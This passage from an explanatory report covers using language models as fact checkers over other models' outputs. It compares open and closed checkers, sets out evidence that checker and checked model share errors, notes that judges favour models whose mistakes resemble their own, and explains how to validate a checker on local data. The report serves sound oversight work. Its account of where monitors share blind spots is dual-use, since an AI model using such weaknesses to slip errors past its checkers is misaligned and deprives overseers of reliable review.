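The figure for RAGTruth is low partly because the two models have opposite thresholds. The Decider mostly misses errors, while GPT-6 Sol mostly raises false alarms. Even on this dataset, where they look most different, the models share more errors than chance would produce. Both were wrong on the same responses about 4% of the time, compared with about 1.3% if their mistakes had been independent among supported responses and among unsupported ones.

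Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that make similar mistakes to their own. The researchers had nine open models judge 39 other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5 72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The preference remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy, and it was generally stronger in judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters. Using a judge from a different company helps only if that judge also makes different mistakes.

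Second, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues also found. In this study, the pattern held across 130 models, even in comparisons between models from different developers. Choosing the most capable overseer may therefore mean choosing one that makes the same mistakes as the model it oversees. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the study shows only a correlation.

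The same research supports using small models in training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on a task, then used their answers to train models with 7 to 9 billion. The larger models improved by 7.4 points on average and became more accurate than the small ones. They gained most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes at the start, because a small model can be less accurate overall and still be right where the larger one is wrong.

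### Open or closed checkers

Perplexity charges two cents per million input tokens to run the Decider on its own service, so price is no longer the main argument for running an open model locally. A hospital with a few thousand texts to check would spend far more on a computer that could hold a 27-billion-parameter model. Price depends more on a model's design than on its size. In Li, Miao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8 27B, the model behind the Decider, cost between $3 and $5 per 1,000 judgments when it reasoned before answering, roughly a hundred times what the Decider cost on RAGTruth.

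Privacy and stability are stronger arguments for open models. An organization that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to another company. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, so error rates stay comparable from year to year. A closed service can change without notice, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn that most of the model names they used do not specify a fixed version. Even over a short time, Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of one set of items that it judged five times. The Decider gave identical answers in two runs a few minutes apart.

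When a model is open, users can also see where its mistakes might come from. The Decider's published training code uses one of OpenAI's models to label some of the examples, so the Decider may have inherited some of that model's errors and may be a less independent check on OpenAI's models. TypeSafe discloses nothing about Jev's training data.

Closed models still do better on some of the hardest tasks. GPT-6 Sol was clearly better than the Decider on summaries, on text from stronger writers, and on contradictions and instructions. Closed services also need no local hardware or specialist staff. Li, Miao and colleagues tested eight inexpensive or open models as a first stage before GPT-6 Astra. Only Jev, a closed model, stayed within two points of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on both sets of answer pairs while saving at least 30% of GPT-6 Astra's fee on each.

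A reasonable compromise is to run an open checker locally on everything and send a closed model only the doubtful items that contain nothing confidential. People can review the doubtful items that are confidential. The open checker may be enough by itself for answers to questions and descriptions of data, but the evidence favors using the stronger closed model more often for summaries.

### Validating a checker on local data

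Published error rates are poor predictors of how a checker will perform on a particular organization's text. In Liu, Xue and colleagues' study, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in decision models' overconfidence, compared with 15% for the choice of model. A threshold that works well on news summaries may therefore fail on discharge notes, even with the same model.

Validating a checker starts with a sample of claims from the system it will oversee, along with the evidence the checker will receive. If the checker has to search for evidence, the test should include that step, because strong models missed most medical errors when they relied on search. Two people should agree on how to treat partly supported claims, then label each claim before seeing any model's verdict. They should mark ambiguous claims separately instead of forcing a label.

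When errors are rare, measuring a checker's miss rate takes many labeled claims. A random sample of 1,000 claims with 5% unsupported contains only 50 errors. If the checker misses about 30% of them, the margin of error on the miss rate is 13 points either way. Labeling only the claims the checker flagged takes less work, but it gives no information about what the checker missed.

A better plan is to sample flagged and accepted claims separately and weight the results by the size of each group. In the example with 10,000 claims, the Decider accepts 9,353, of which about 157 are unsupported. A random sample of 700 accepted claims would contain about 12 of these errors. Reviewers can find more by adding accepted claims that a second, stricter checker flagged. They still need the random sample, because both checkers may miss the same errors.

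Candidate checkers should judge the same claims, which makes the comparison more precise and shows how much their mistakes overlap. The results should separate misses from false alarms, and summaries, answers and medical claims from one another. If one checker is much cheaper, the organization can then calculate whether the more expensive one catches enough additional errors to justify its price and false alarms.

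The organization should choose the confidence threshold on one part of the labeled data and test it on another. Li, Miao and colleagues found that picking the threshold that looked best on about 100 labeled items carried a 45% risk of falling more than two points below GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. They reduced the risk to about 5% by judging each threshold by the lower end of its accuracy's confidence interval, which sends more items to the expensive model. Their items were pairs of answers. A fact checker needs a much larger or more targeted sample, because 100 randomly chosen claims with a 5% error rate would include only about five errors.

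The test needs repeating whenever the checker, the prompt, the search system or the overseen model changes. A change of overseen model is the easiest to forget, but the Decider's results on RAGTruth suggest that a checker can work well on one model's text and poorly on the text of the better model that replaces it.
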